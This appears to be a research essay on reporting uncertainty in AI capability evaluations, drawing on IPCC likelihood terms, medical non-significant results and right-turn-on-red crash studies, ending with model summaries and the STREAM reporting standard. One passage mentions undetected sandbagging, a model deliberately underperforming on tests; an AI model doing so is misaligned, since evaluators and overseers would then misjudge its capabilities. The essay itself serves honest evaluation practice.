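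IPCC reports have mixed up low probability with poorly known probability. *Communicating future sea-level rise uncertainty and ambiguity to assessment users* (Kopp, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 2023) quotes a passage from the 1995 report about a possible surge of the West Antarctic ice sheet. The passage says that a lack of knowledge limited the IPCC's ability to quantify the risk, but then calls the likelihood low. The 2021 report defines "low-likelihood, high-impact" outcomes as those whose probability is low "or not well known". Readers who see only the label will assume that the probability is low.

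Direct evidence on how people interpret "low confidence" is scarce. In *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022) asked IPCC authors what probabilities they would attach to "likely" and "very unlikely" when paired with high or medium confidence. With medium confidence, their ranges were about three percentage points wider than with high confidence, and closer to 50%. This made "very unlikely" events seem more probable, whereas the feared misreading is that lower confidence makes an event seem less probable. But the survey did not include "low confidence", which people may interpret differently.

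The authors often departed from the official definitions too. Half of their ranges for "likely" fell within the IPCC's range when the term was paired with high confidence, but only 18% did when it was paired with medium confidence.

### How people read "very unlikely"

In *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009) gave 223 volunteers from the University of Illinois community 13 sentences based on the IPCC's 2007 report. The volunteers estimated the probability that the report's authors had in mind. Some saw only the words, some could also open the IPCC's table of definitions, and the rest saw a numerical range beside each term.

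| Term | IPCC definition | Median estimate, no numbers in the sentence | Median estimate, numbers in the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very likely | Over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| Likely | Over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| Unlikely | Under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| Very unlikely | Under 10% | 33% | 17% |

People gave "unlikely" and "very unlikely" the same median probability when the sentence contained no numbers. Adding the IPCC's numerical ranges to the sentence cut the share of estimates outside those ranges from 53% to 41%. A separate table of definitions helped only slightly.

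A later study collected almost 11,000 responses from 25 samples in 17 languages. In every sample, people interpreted the terms as probabilities closer to 50% than the IPCC intended, according to Budescu (2016), *Improving communication of uncertainty in the IPCC reports*. The mean estimate for "very unlikely" was 41%, according to Mother Jones' *It Is "Very Likely" That Scientists Are Confusing Us About Global Warming* (2014). Most people took "very likely" to mean around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works.

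Including numbers in the sentence roughly doubled the share of correct readings for these two terms, from under a fifth to about a third. But only about 40% of people matched the IPCC's definitions across all the terms. Budescu told SciDev.Net's Verma, Howgego and Padma that some people may have let their own opinions about the climate affect their answers.

Some of the drift towards 50% is probably an artefact. Nobody can guess below 0%, so careless answers can only push the mean for "very unlikely" up. But a few careless people couldn't have raised the median to 33% in the Illinois study.

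This misreading can make a danger seem larger or smaller. If a developer writes that its model is "very unlikely" to have crossed a capability threshold, meaning a chance below 10%, many readers may think the chance is one in three. They may also take "very likely", meant as over 90%, to mean 70%.

Wording can also change what people think about, even when it barely changes the probability they understand. *Negative verbal probabilities undermine communication of climate science* (Juanchich, Teigen and colleagues, 2025) reports eight experiments with 4,150 people. In one, 481 UK residents read either that an outcome was "unlikely" or that there was "a small possibility" of it. They took these to mean about 24% and 19%. Asked to complete a sentence about sea-level rise, 60% of those given "unlikely" chose an amount that no climate model on the chart had produced, compared with 11% of those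 given "a small possibility". When a scientist said "unlikely", 48% of people thought the scientist was disagreeing with other scientists, compared with 22% for "a small possibility".

Juanchich and colleagues found that people thought more scientists agreed with a forecast when it gave a numerical range (a 10–33% probability) than when it used the word "unlikely".

### Sea-level rise and the missing ice

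Sea level rises partly because warmer water expands and partly because ice on land melts. Ice sheets can also flow into the sea faster, and by 2007 scientists had observed changes in them that existing models couldn't explain. In its 2007 report, the IPCC decided that it couldn't assess how likely faster flow was, and the projections in the summary table covered a "model-based range excluding future rapid dynamical changes in ice flows".

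The full chapter estimated that faster flow could add up to 17 cm by the end of the century under the highest emissions, but the authors left this out of the totals. The summary's text warned that larger values were possible and that nobody knew enough to give an upper bound. A planner who copied only the numbers from the table would have missed both points.

The claim that readers took the 2007 range as complete is plausible but poorly documented, and it is unclear how many planners did so. Kopp and colleagues say only that the format "may have" led some to rely on the partial range. The UK's 2009 assessment did use the warning and developed a separate high-end scenario for contingency planning.

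There is better evidence of misreading after the 2013 report. The report took the range that covered the middle 90% of its model results and called it "likely", meaning a probability of about two thirds. It used the lower probability because the models were thought to leave out some of the uncertainty, but the summary table explained this only in a footnote.

Kopp and colleagues looked at five regional assessments that used these numbers and had no IPCC author on the team. Four treated the range as having a 90% probability, and the fifth used the IPCC's standard definition of 66% to 100%. None used the meaning the authors intended.

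The mistake matters most to people who plan for high outcomes. If sea level is equally likely to fall above or below the range, someone who believes the range covers 90% will infer a 5% chance of exceeding the top, when the intended figure is about 17%. An AI evaluator who widens an interval to allow for weak elicitation could have the same problem, because a reader who takes it for an ordinary 95% interval will undo the allowance.

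In the 2013 report, the IPCC also warned that the collapse of parts of the Antarctic ice sheet could add several tenths of a metre to sea level. Four of the five assessments considered such a contribution, but only one cited the IPCC's warning as the reason. Most of the experts apparently knew about the risk already, but a reader who didn't would have depended on the warning.

The 2021 report gives two sets of sea-level projections. The main set covers only processes that could be projected with at least medium confidence. The other set has low confidence and includes results from a model in which tall ice cliffs collapse and from a survey of experts' judgements. Under very high emissions, these extra processes could add more than a metre by 2100. The report includes the low-confidence projections in the same main tables and charts as the others, and its summary for policymakers shows the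 high-end case as a dashed line.

Kopp and colleagues say that whether this works still needs study. They had all taken part in IPCC work, so they were partly assessing their own format. In one early sign of its effect, a US government task force used the 2021 report to lower its highest sea-level scenario for this century from 2.5 metres to 2.0. Stating a high-end estimate openly can therefore make planners either more or less alarmed.

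California's experience suggests that planners will use a high-end figure if an assessment's table includes it. The state's 2017 assessment listed an extreme scenario, with no probability attached, beside its ordinary projections. Officials drew boxes around columns of that table in their 2018 planning guidance. They recommended the extreme scenario for decisions with very low tolerance for risk and an ordinary projection where more risk was acceptable.

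Scientists in Maryland made the opposite choice and moved their less certain projections from a table into the text. An early draft of their assessment had both kinds of projection in tables, and they worried that readers would miss the difference in confidence. Their concern was reasonable, since a number in a table can look better supported than it is. The IPCC tries to avoid both problems with its dashed line and "low confidence" label.

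### How negotiators and officials use uncertain forecasts

Policymakers don't necessarily respond to evidence as the general public does. To test this, Bosetti, Weber and colleagues interviewed 217 policymakers from more than 100 countries at the 2015 Paris climate conference (*COP21 Climate Negotiators' Responses to Climate Model Forecasts*, 2017). More than half were climate negotiators, eight of whom led their delegations.

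Bosetti and colleagues asked policymakers for the probability that warming by 2100 would fall into each of four ranges, then showed them forecasts from climate models and let them revise their answers. The policymakers gave the forecasts less weight than their own prior beliefs, but they moved closer to the forecasts when they saw the individual models' estimates along with the overall range. European MBA students started with similar beliefs but ended up closer to the forecasts than the policymakers did, and seeing the individual estimates made no difference to their answers.

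Sticking to a prior belief can be reasonable, because a well-informed person should change their beliefs less in response to new evidence than someone who knows little. The negotiators may have had good reasons for their beliefs. But because the groups differed, a chart tested only on students might not work for officials.

Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, worked with the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank to show policymakers, practitioners and researchers the results of studies of development programmes. The participants changed their beliefs more after good news than after bad, and were "relatively insensitive to confidence intervals". Vivalt, in *Variance neglect*, describes this insensitivity as failing to take the spread of the estimates adequately into account.

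A reader with this habit would be too reassured by an imprecise test when a model scores below expectations. In the earlier example of such a model, doubling the test's standard error raised the chance of a crossing from 3.9% to 18.6%, and someone who ignored the error bar would miss the difference. If the model had scored above expectations, the same reader would be too alarmed by an imprecise result.

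The volunteers in Illinois did notice how wide the ranges were. When Budescu and colleagues printed narrower ranges beside the words, the volunteers' own estimates of what each term covered also narrowed. But they only had to say what the authors meant. Deciding how much to change one's mind because of an interval is harder, and printing the interval may not be enough to help readers do that.

### Trust when scientists admit uncertainty

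Climate research suggests that whether wide error bars make readers distrust evaluators depends on how the evaluators describe the uncertainty. In *Acknowledging uncertainty impacts public acceptance of climate scientists’ predictions*, Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019) showed a nationally representative sample of Americans different versions of a sea-level prediction. Some people saw only the most likely rise, others also saw a worst case, and others saw both a best and a worst case.

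Giving both ends of the range increased people's trust in scientists and their acceptance of the message. Adding only the worst case did not. Half of the respondents also read that storm surges could make the damage worse in unpredictable ways, as Stanford University (2019) describes. This statement undermined the benefit of giving both ends, Howe explains in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*

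*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles et al., 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people, including one on the BBC News website. Admitting uncertainty reduced trust in the numbers and their source only a little, and mostly when the researchers described it in words rather than as a numerical range. The topics included immigration and unemployment as well as global warming, so the result is not limited to climate figures.

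Evaluators who report an interval that covers only sampling error need to warn readers about what it leaves out. Howe's results suggest that the interval will help their credibility but the warning may hurt it. They should still give the warning, since trust in an incomplete interval is misplaced. They can make it more specific by estimating the size of each omitted error, as METR did when it calculated how different analyses would change its time horizons. Some errors, such as undetected sandbagging, can't be credibly estimated, and evaluators have to say so in the report.

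### Uncertainty as a reason for delay

Budescu and colleagues wrote in 2009 that some critics used uncertainty as an excuse to dismiss the IPCC's findings altogether. An IPCC author made the same complaint in the survey by Kause and colleagues. Both reports come from people who disagree with the critics, and neither shows whether uncertainty causes delay.

In an experiment that Juanchich and colleagues cite, people playing a computer game were less likely to evacuate an area when they read that a landslide was "unlikely" than when they read that it had "a small probability", although the risk was the same. This is evidence that wording can affect whether people take precautions, at least when nothing real is at stake.

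The evidence for an effect on climate policy is weaker. In *Public trust in science undermined by UN risk language* (2025), a University of Essex summary, Juanchich warns that "unlikely" may make people less willing to support action. But in one of the experiments, with 802 people, the wording did not significantly affect their concern. In another, the positive wording increased concern about rising temperatures.

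People's existing views also affect which part of an uncertain message they accept. According to The Living Library's *How people update beliefs about climate change*, people who strongly believed in man-made climate change revised their beliefs far more after unexpectedly bad news than after good news, while doubters did the opposite. A wide range contains both kinds of news, so it could push the two groups' beliefs further apart without changing what either group wants to do.

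Waiting can be sensible if better information will arrive soon, acting now is expensive, and the harm can be undone later. Uncertainty alone doesn't justify waiting. If damage grows at an increasing rate with warming, a wider range of warming estimates around the same mean makes the expected damage larger.

The 2021 IPCC report estimates both how high the sea will be in a given year and when it will pass heights from half a metre to two metres. For the lower heights, the uncertainty is much more about when the sea will reach them than whether it will. A town can therefore choose a measure that is worthwhile in any case and agree in advance what it will do as the sea approaches a particular height.

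Evaluators could do the same for an AI capability threshold. Suppose time horizons double every four months and the best model has a horizon of 12 hours, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. On the central estimate, models will reach a 40-hour threshold in about seven months. At the low end of the interval they will take about a year, and at the high end they have already passed it. With these dates, a developer can start preparing safeguards before settling whether today's model has passed the threshold. The dates assume the trend continues, so the report should also show dates for faster and slower trends.

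### Applying this to AI evaluations

The advice to print numbers beside words should apply to AI reports too, because the problem is with ordinary language. But the IPCC's ranges are too broad for some safety decisions. "Very unlikely" covers 0% to 10%, so even a reader who knows the definition can't tell whether the risk is above a 2% cut-off. Dhami and Mandel argue more generally, in *Communicating uncertainty using words and numbers*, that attaching a range to a word doesn't remove the word's imprecision. Budescu and colleagues recommend giving a narrower range whenever the evidence supports one.

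They also advise authors to define an event before giving its probability. People can disagree about whether a large, abrupt change in ocean currents is "very unlikely" because they disagree about what counts as large. "Meaningful uplift" is vague in the same way, and attaching a percentage to it won't make it clearer.

Climate scientists can compare their models with decades of measurements, and the IPCC has had more than 30 years to revise its language and see how people use it. AI developers replace their models within months and have few real incidents to compare with their forecasts. More of their uncertainty is therefore the kind the IPCC would put on its confidence scale, and there is less evidence about how people read that scale than about how they read the likelihood scale.

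Far fewer people read AI evaluations than climate assessments, and many of them are specialists. Evaluators can therefore give longer explanations, and a regulator can ask them what an interval covers. But professionals can also misread ranges, as the four regional teams did with the 2013 range. Many other people will know an evaluation only from a headline or a copied chart, so the most important qualification has to be in the sentence or chart they are likely to see.

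The largest difference between climate assessments and reports on AI capabilities may be who writes them. IPCC authors don't profit if governments judge a risk to be small, while an AI developer usually does if its model looks safe enough to release. The increase in trust that Howe and colleagues found may not extend to a company describing its own product, and perhaps it shouldn't. A developer also has more to gain from choosing a reassuring term after seeing the result. It could make this harder by publishing the definitions of its terms before testing, as the IPCC does for its authors, and by letting an outside reviewer check that the evidence fits the chosen term.

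## How readers of medical evidence take inconclusive results

Readers of medical research often see an inconclusive result stated as a conclusion rather than as a range of possible effects. For example, a trial compares two treatments, the P value is above 0.05, and the researchers report "no significant difference". Many readers take this to mean that the treatments work equally well, but the trial may have been too small to detect a difference.

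### Trials too small to find a difference

Altman and Bland (1995), in *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence*, objected to doctors calling trials "negative" when they find no significant difference between treatments. The word implies that the trial has shown there is no difference, when usually it has only failed to show that there is one. They cited a review of 71 such trials published in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Only 30% had enough patients for a 90% chance of detecting even a 50% difference in effectiveness, and a similar sample from 1988 was no better.

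One of their examples is a trial that compared octreotide, a drug, with sclerotherapy, in which doctors inject bleeding veins to seal them. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but enrolled 100. They concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although their 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points.

According to Altman and Bland, the trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference the researchers considered worthwhile was real. A rough calculation from the sample sizes gives a figure closer to 10%, but even then, a doctor who had thought the difference 50% likely before the trial should still have thought it about 49% likely afterwards.

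When trials are small, doctors can miss a real benefit for years. Reviewers pooled 24 trials of drugs that dissolve blood clots after a heart attack, mostly streptokinase, and found that the drugs cut deaths by 22%. Only five of the trials had found a significant effect on their own, so a doctor who counted trials would have counted 19 against the drugs and five in favor. But if the drugs had done nothing, there would have been less than a 1% chance that five or more trials would reach significance. Altman and Bland say doctors took a long time to appreciate streptokinase because most of the trials weren't significant.

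Altman and Bland thought it was usually reasonable to reject a new treatment until there is positive evidence for it, but doubted that the same rule suits public hazards, because people remain exposed while officials wait for proof of harm. In 1995, they listed several hazards that people were dismissing because "there is no evidence". Two of these were that BSE, or "mad cow disease", might spread from cattle to people and that a chemical in cot mattresses might cause sudden infant deaths. Seven months later, the British government announced that BSE had probably infected people. In 1998, an official expert group found no support for the mattress theory.

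### How common the mistake is among researchers

In *Scientists rise up against statistical significance*, Amrhein, Greenland and McShane (2019) called for an end to the dismissal of possibly crucial effects, with the support of more than 800 signatories. According to Boyes's (2019) summary of their evidence, surveys of hundreds of articles found that around half wrongly interpreted a non-significant result as "no difference" or "no effect". The 791 articles came from five journals in psychology, sociology and conservation biology, so the rate in medical trials may differ.

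Blakeley McShane, one of the three, had earlier studied the mistake with David Gal. They surveyed the editorial board of *Psychological Science* and people who had published in leading journals, including the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One question described an imaginary trial in which one group of patients lived 8.2 months on average and the other 7.5. Respondents only had to say which group had lived longer on average. The P value has no bearing on the answer, but they were much less likely to answer correctly when it was 0.27 than when it was 0.01.

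The P value still influenced researchers when McShane and Gal asked them to make a decision based on the evidence, but less than when the task was to judge what the evidence showed. Someone who has to act on a result may therefore interpret it better than someone who only summarises it.

Statisticians agree that this is a mistake but disagree about the remedy. Amrhein and colleagues want to abandon the concept of statistical significance. *Statistical significance and its critics* replies that teachers should explain the fallacy and keep significance tests, because the theory behind them already rules out the inference. Harshman (2004), in *Significance Testing Cuts Both Ways*, wanted researchers to meet the 5% level when they claim "no difference", just as they do when they claim a difference. Non-inferiority margins apply the same idea.

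Researchers have been advised for decades not to treat a non-significant result as evidence of no effect. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, wrote that many biologists still do. The mistake can also affect policy. *Next steps after airing disagreement on a scientific issue with policy implications* criticises a study for rejecting three hypotheses about how viruses affect wild salmon on the grounds that the results weren't significant. The study was relevant to a dispute over whether one of the viruses threatens salmon in the Pacific.

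A non-significant result from a large trial can be good evidence that a treatment does little. *Bayesian reanalysis of null results reported in medicine* examines all 207 original articles that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published in 2015. About a fifth reported no effect on at least one primary outcome. For 43 such results, the researchers calculated a Bayes factor, which here is how many times more probable the data are if the treatment has no effect than if it has one. The evidence for no effect was strong on average but varied widely, and larger trials generally provided stronger evidence.

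A reader who dismisses every non-significant result as uninformative is therefore also wrong. But the Bayes factor depends on which effects the researchers compare with "no effect". If they mostly consider large effects, the Bayes factor can favour "no effect" even though a small but important effect remains possible.

### Abstracts and news stories with a favourable slant

Medical researchers use the word "spin" for reporting that makes a treatment look more beneficial than the results show. Boutron and colleagues (2014), in *Impact of Spin in the Abstracts of Articles Reporting Results*, tested its effect on 300 clinicians. Each clinician read the abstract of a cancer trial whose main result was not significant. Half of them, chosen at random, read a version with spin, and the other half read a version without. The clinicians included trial investigators and people who had published randomised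 trials, according to The ASCO Post's *Abstract ‘Spin’ Affects Interpretation of Trial Outcome*.

The clinicians rated the benefit of the treatment from 0 to 10. Spin raised the average rating by 0.71 points, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.07 to 1.35, so the effect could range from negligible to fairly large. Clinicians who read the version with spin also rated the trial's rigor 0.59 points lower on average. They may have sensed a problem with the trial and still thought better of the treatment. Boutron and colleagues found no significant difference in how important the clinicians thought the trial was, which doesn't prove that spin had no effect on those ratings.

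*Three randomized controlled trials evaluating the impact of “spin” in health news stories* found a larger effect among patients and caregivers, who read news stories about drug studies. Spin raised their average rating of the benefit by 1.7 points for laboratory and animal studies, 1.8 for early trials without randomisation and 2.3 (from 4.9 to 7.2) for later randomised trials. These experiments don't prove that patients are easier to mislead than clinicians, because the two groups read different material and the news stories were not specifically about non-significant results.

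In all of these experiments, the spin exaggerated a benefit. An AI developer with an inconclusive test would be tempted to play down a possible harm instead, and readers might respond differently to that.

### Right turns on red

In the 1970s, American officials acted as if a non-significant increase in harm showed safety. After the 1973 oil crisis, many states considered letting drivers turn right at a red light to save fuel. Virginia already allowed this where a sign permitted it, and its legislature asked for a study of whether to change the rule. *Right Turn on Red* (Parker, Jordan and colleagues, 1976) compared crashes at 20 intersections in the year before and the year after the signs went up.

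| Outcome | Before | After | Change | 95% interval for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All crashes | 308 | 337 | +9% | −6% to +28% |
| All crashes per million trips | 1.79 | 1.86 | +4% | −11% to +21% |
| Crashes causing injury | 43 | 60 | +40% | −6% to +106% |

Parker and colleagues gave no intervals for these changes, so the ones here come from a simple calculation that treats the crashes as independent random events. They reported that none of the changes was statistically significant and concluded that turning right on red had not increased crashes. They expected no increase if Virginia allowed it wherever no sign prohibited it.

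They treated a non-significant rise in crashes as no rise, but they treated a non-significant 13.5% fall in near misses and similar conflicts between vehicles as real. Their abstract says that conflicts "and thereby crash potential are actually reduced".

The officials who sent the study to the governor wrote that they could "discern no significant hazard". They expected a few minor crashes but thought the savings would far outweigh them. Alan M. Voorhees and Associates' national study, *Right-turn-on-red* (1976), also concluded that every state could adopt the rule without sacrificing safety. Virginia's new rule took effect on 1 January 1977, according to VTRC's *The Impact of General Permissive Right and Left Turn on Red Legislation* (1978).

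The road safety researcher Ezra Hauer made the case well known. His paper *The harm done by tests of significance* (2004) describes it as one of three episodes in which significance tests led people to misread their data. Virginia's was one of several small studies with similar results. In four others, researchers expected 19, 287, 74 and 81 crashes without the change and counted 24, 313, 92 and 87 with it. None of these increases is statistically significant on its own. With Virginia's included, the total rises from 769 expected crashes to 853 counted, an increase of 11%. Chance alone would produce a difference that large only about 4% of the time.

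Allowing for traffic makes that calculation less convincing. Virginia's intersections had about 5% more traffic in the second year, which by itself would have raised 308 crashes to about 324. After that correction, the combined increase is 9%, and chance would produce an increase that large nearly 10% of the time. Parker and colleagues also described studies in Indiana and Oklahoma in which total crashes fell, although the fall in Indiana was again not significant. The small studies were at most weak evidence of harm.

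*Statistical power and underpowered statistics*, in Statistics Done Wrong, gives the counts of 308 and 337 crashes but not the traffic or the causes. Parker and colleagues classified 322 of the 337 later crashes as not involving a turn on red, almost exactly the number expected from traffic growth. The other 15 definitely or possibly involved one. Of the 60 injury crashes, 58 did not involve a turn on red, so the 40% rise in injury crashes is weak evidence about the new rule's effect.

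Fifteen extra crashes would be a 4% to 5% increase. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 4% increase, Parker and colleagues would have needed around 10,000 crashes in each period, or roughly 650 intersections like the 20 they studied.

Later researchers got clearer answers by counting only the crashes that the new rule was likely to cause. Preusser, Leaf and colleagues (1981), in *The Effect of Right-Turn-On-Red on Pedestrian and Bicyclist Accidents*, used police records from three states and New Orleans. After the rule changed, vehicles turning right at traffic lights hit 43% to 107% more pedestrians and 72% to 123% more cyclists, depending on the place. The rule took effect on three different dates across these places, and each increase coincided with the local date. Crashes involving other manoeuvres at traffic lights did not rise by a similar amount.

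*Adoption of right turn on red* (Zador, Moshman and Marcus) compared six states that changed their laws with three that didn't. Right-turn crashes rose by over 20% more in the states that changed. *Right-turn-on-red and accidents* (Joksch, 1982) reanalysed the same data and got 14%, while *Right-turn-on-red laws and motor vehicle crashes* (Zador, 1984) got 18%. All three analyses found an increase, though they disagreed about its size.

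These large percentages apply to a small share of pedestrian accidents. In the three states that Preusser and colleagues studied, vehicles turning right at lights accounted for 1.5% of all pedestrian accidents before the change and 2.3% after it. If nothing else changed, that is about eight extra accidents for every 1,000. Preusser and colleagues also found few deaths, probably because the vehicles were moving slowly, so there is little evidence for the claim in Statistics Done Wrong that the misreading "cost lives".

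Legislators might have accepted the extra accidents in return for the savings in time and fuel. But they should have been weighing a probable increase, mostly in accidents involving pedestrians and cyclists, and the studies reported no increase.

Averages can hide harm in AI evaluations in the same way. If a model helps a great deal with one dangerous step and not at all with 19 others, a test of the average over all 20 steps may well show no significant effect, even if that one step is where most attackers fail.

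### How reviewers word uncertain findings

Many reviewers of medical evidence now use GRADE, an alternative to reporting "no significant difference" that rates the certainty of evidence as high, moderate, low or very low. They normally start evidence from randomised trials at "high" and lower the rating for problems such as biased methods, conflicting results or a wide confidence interval. A low rating, like the IPCC's confidence terms, describes the evidence and not how likely the outcome is.

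In guidance for GRADE, Santesso and colleagues (2020) recommend sentences that combine the size of the effect with the certainty of the evidence. The table shows the pattern for a treatment meant to reduce deaths.

| Certainty | Estimate shows an important reduction | Estimate shows no important difference |
|---|---|---|
| High | The treatment reduces deaths | The treatment results in little to no difference in deaths |
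| Moderate | It probably reduces deaths | It probably results in little to no difference |
| Low | It may reduce deaths | It may result in little to no difference |
| Very low | The evidence is very uncertain | The evidence is very uncertain |

The choice among these sentences doesn't depend on the P value. A trial with a non-significant result can support "may reduce deaths" if its best estimate is an important reduction. A reviewer can't claim with high certainty that a treatment makes little difference if the interval includes a large difference. For the Active Site trial, whose main interval ran from a 76% cut in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase, "the evidence is very uncertain" is probably the fairest wording.

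"May result in little to no difference" describes low-certainty evidence, but a reader who doesn't know the rating system could find it as reassuring as "no significant difference", which is a problem when the subject is safety. Readers also have to learn that "probably" and "may" stand for different ratings, much as they do with the IPCC's terms.

Santesso and colleagues tested a new format for summaries of medical reviews in a randomised trial published in 2015. Members of the public understood it better than the old format. The new format used standard sentences but also changed the layout and the presentation of numbers, so the trial can't show how much the sentences help by themselves.

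### Patients who treat the unknown as worse

People can also make the opposite mistake and treat an uncertain risk as worse than a known one. The economist Daniel Ellsberg described this preference in 1961. Suppose one urn holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and another holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. If drawing a red ball wins a prize, many people prefer the first urn, and they still prefer it if black wins instead. The second urn can't hold both fewer than 50 red balls and fewer than 50 black ones, so these people must be avoiding the uncertainty itself, which psychologists call ambiguity aversion.

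Han and colleagues (2011) gave 240 adults aged 40 or over a hypothetical estimate of their own risk of bowel cancer, either as a single figure or as a range. People who saw a range worried more, especially if they read it as text rather than in a chart, or if they were less optimistic by temperament. Because the risk was hypothetical and the experiment measured feelings rather than choices, it doesn't show that patients would make worse decisions.

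The extra worry is hard to justify by the numbers alone. If a patient's risk is equally likely to be anything from 1% to 9%, the chance of getting the disease is 5%, the same as for a patient whose risk is known to be 5%. Someone who reads "1% to 9%" as 9% overestimates that chance by nearly a factor of two. A wide range can be a good reason to order another test, since the result might change the treatment, but it doesn't mean the patient is more likely to be ill.

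The clinicians and researchers in the earlier studies tended to overlook uncertainty, while the members of the public in this one were troubled by it. Expertise may explain some of the difference, and so may the wording. "No significant difference" leaves out the bad end of the interval, whereas a range for a person's own cancer risk states it. None of these experiments gave experts and patients the same result in both forms, so the experiments can't separate the two explanations.

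## Writing the result, table and chart

Suppose evaluators draw 40 hacking tasks at random from a large pool and give a model one attempt at each. It solves one. The developer has promised stronger safeguards for any model that would solve at least 10% of the pool. The point estimate is 2.5%, but the one-sided 95% upper bound is about 11%, so the evaluators can't rule out that the model has reached the threshold.

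### Three summaries of the same test

A misleading summary might read: "The model solved only 2.5% of the tasks, well below our 10% threshold. We found no evidence of a dangerous hacking capability."

An alarmist one might read: "The model carried out a successful cyber attack. Its true success rate may be as high as 11%, above the level we consider dangerous."

An accurate summary would be: "The model solved 1 of 40 hacking tasks (2.5%). This does not rule out a success rate of 10%, the level at which we add safeguards, because the 95% upper bound is 11%. The result fits a rate near 2.5% much better than one of 10%, but better tools might have raised the score. We have switched on the safeguards until we finish a larger test."

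The misleading summary compares the point estimate with the threshold and omits the interval. "Only" and "well below" make the gap sound certain, so the accurate version replaces them with the upper bound. "No evidence" is also wrong, because solving one task is some evidence of the capability.

Every number in the alarmist summary is correct, but it gives only the top of the interval, so a reader would think 11% about as plausible as any lower rate. A true rate of 2.5% is nearly six times as likely as a rate of 10% to produce exactly one success in 40 attempts. The phrase "a successful cyber attack" also leaves out the 39 failures and the fact that this was a test.

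The accurate summary starts with the count because 2.5% could also come from 100 successes in 4,000, which would easily rule out the threshold. It ends with what the developer is doing, so that readers don't have to guess what "does not rule out" means in practice.

### Eight things to state

A full write-up needs more detail, preferably in this order:

| Statement | Wording for the invented result |
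|---|---|
| 1. Question and threshold | Would the model solve at least 10% of this pool of hacking tasks? We chose that threshold before the test. |
| 2. Estimate and interval | It solved 1 of 40, or 2.5% (90% confidence interval 0.1% to 11%). |
| 3. What the interval leaves out | Better tools or a larger token budget could raise the rate. Human defenders, whom we did not include, would probably lower it. |
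| 4. Upper bound against the threshold | The one-sided 95% upper bound is 11%, just above the threshold. |
| 5. Chance of missing the capability | A model with a true rate of 10% would do this badly in 8% of such tests. |
| 6. Conclusion | We have not ruled out a rate of 10%, and we have not shown one. |
| 7. Action meanwhile | We have switched on the safeguards. |
| 8. What would settle it | We will run 89 new tasks with better tools. Four successes or fewer would rule out a rate of 10%. |

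The second statement uses a 90% interval because its upper end equals the one-sided 95% bound. A 95% interval would end at 13%, and readers would wonder why the write-up gave two different upper limits.

Readers can mistake the 8% in the fifth statement for the chance that the model is above the threshold, but calculating that chance would require a prior. The 8% figure is also correct only if the tools let a capable model show what it can do. If weak tools halve the success rate, a model that could reach 10% with good tools would reach only 5% in this test, and would solve one task or none 40% of the time. Running the test on a positive control helps evaluators check whether their tools are that weak.

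The sixth statement has three possible answers: ruled out, not ruled out, or shown. Evaluators can work out before the test which success counts would give each answer. With 40 attempts and a 10% threshold, zero successes would rule out that the model had crossed the threshold, eight or more would show that it had, and one to seven would do neither. A model with a true success rate of 2.5% has only a 36% chance of failing all 40 attempts, so the evaluators could have known in advance that the test would probably be inconclusive for such a model.

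The 89-task test has a 93% chance of ruling out the threshold if the true rate is 2.5%. The evaluators should count its results separately instead of adding tasks to the first 40 until the total looks good.

When evaluators list several tests in one table, they should put the upper bound and the conclusion beside each estimate. These three results are all invented:

| Test | Successes | Estimate | 95% upper bound | 10% threshold |
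|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% | Not ruled out |
| B | 1 of 40 | 2.5% | 11% | Not ruled out |
| C | 10 of 400 | 2.5% | 4.2% | Ruled out |

Someone who saw only the estimates would think test A the most reassuring, though it is the weakest evidence of the three.

### The STREAM standard

STREAM, a reporting standard for chemical and biological evaluations, already covers much of this information. McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) set out its 28 criteria in *STREAM (ChemBio)* after taking comments from 23 experts in government, universities, civil society and AI companies. A report earns half a point for meeting the minimum version of a criterion and a full point for meeting the complete version.

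For full marks, a report must state which scores would rule the capability in or out, and whether the evaluators chose those scores before the test. It must give an uncertainty measure and the number of runs, and describe the prompts, tools and computing budget. It must also state what results would have changed its conclusion, and whether the evaluators registered this in advance. Developers may withhold sensitive details if an independent body confirms that it has seen them.

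STREAM doesn't ask evaluators to compare the upper bound with the threshold. In one of its model answers, any score below 60% is strong evidence against the capability, and in another, a score has an interval of about five points each way. With an interval that wide, a score of 58% would count as strong evidence even though the interval extended to 63%. STREAM also has no criterion for the chance that the test would have missed the capability, though it asks for the number of test questions.

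It asks for several items missing from the eight statements, such as an example question, human experts' scores, and how long staff had to consider the results before release. It also asks about disagreements among the evaluators, which are worth reporting when an upper bound is as close to the threshold as 11% is to 10%.

STREAM covers only how a test is reported, so a badly designed test can earn full marks. McCaslin and colleagues warn against using it to judge whether a model is safe. This version of STREAM is for benchmarks, and for human uplift trials they point evaluators to medical guidelines such as CONSORT, which covers the reporting of clinical trials.

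*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) scored reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria counted, at least one report fully met eight, no report more than partly met another eight, and no report met the remaining seven. No report specified concretely what evidence would have overturned its conclusions, and none fully described its elicitation.

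The companies could quickly improve their reporting by copying one another. All three used versions of the same virology test. Only Google DeepMind gave labelled confidence intervals, but it left out the human expert scores that the other two included.

The o3 report also shows why the third statement matters. OpenAI used an easier, single-answer version of the virology test, on which o3 and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's designers used the harder version they recommend, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. Readers could not have learned from a confidence interval around the 59% that the easier format masked o3's improvement over o1.

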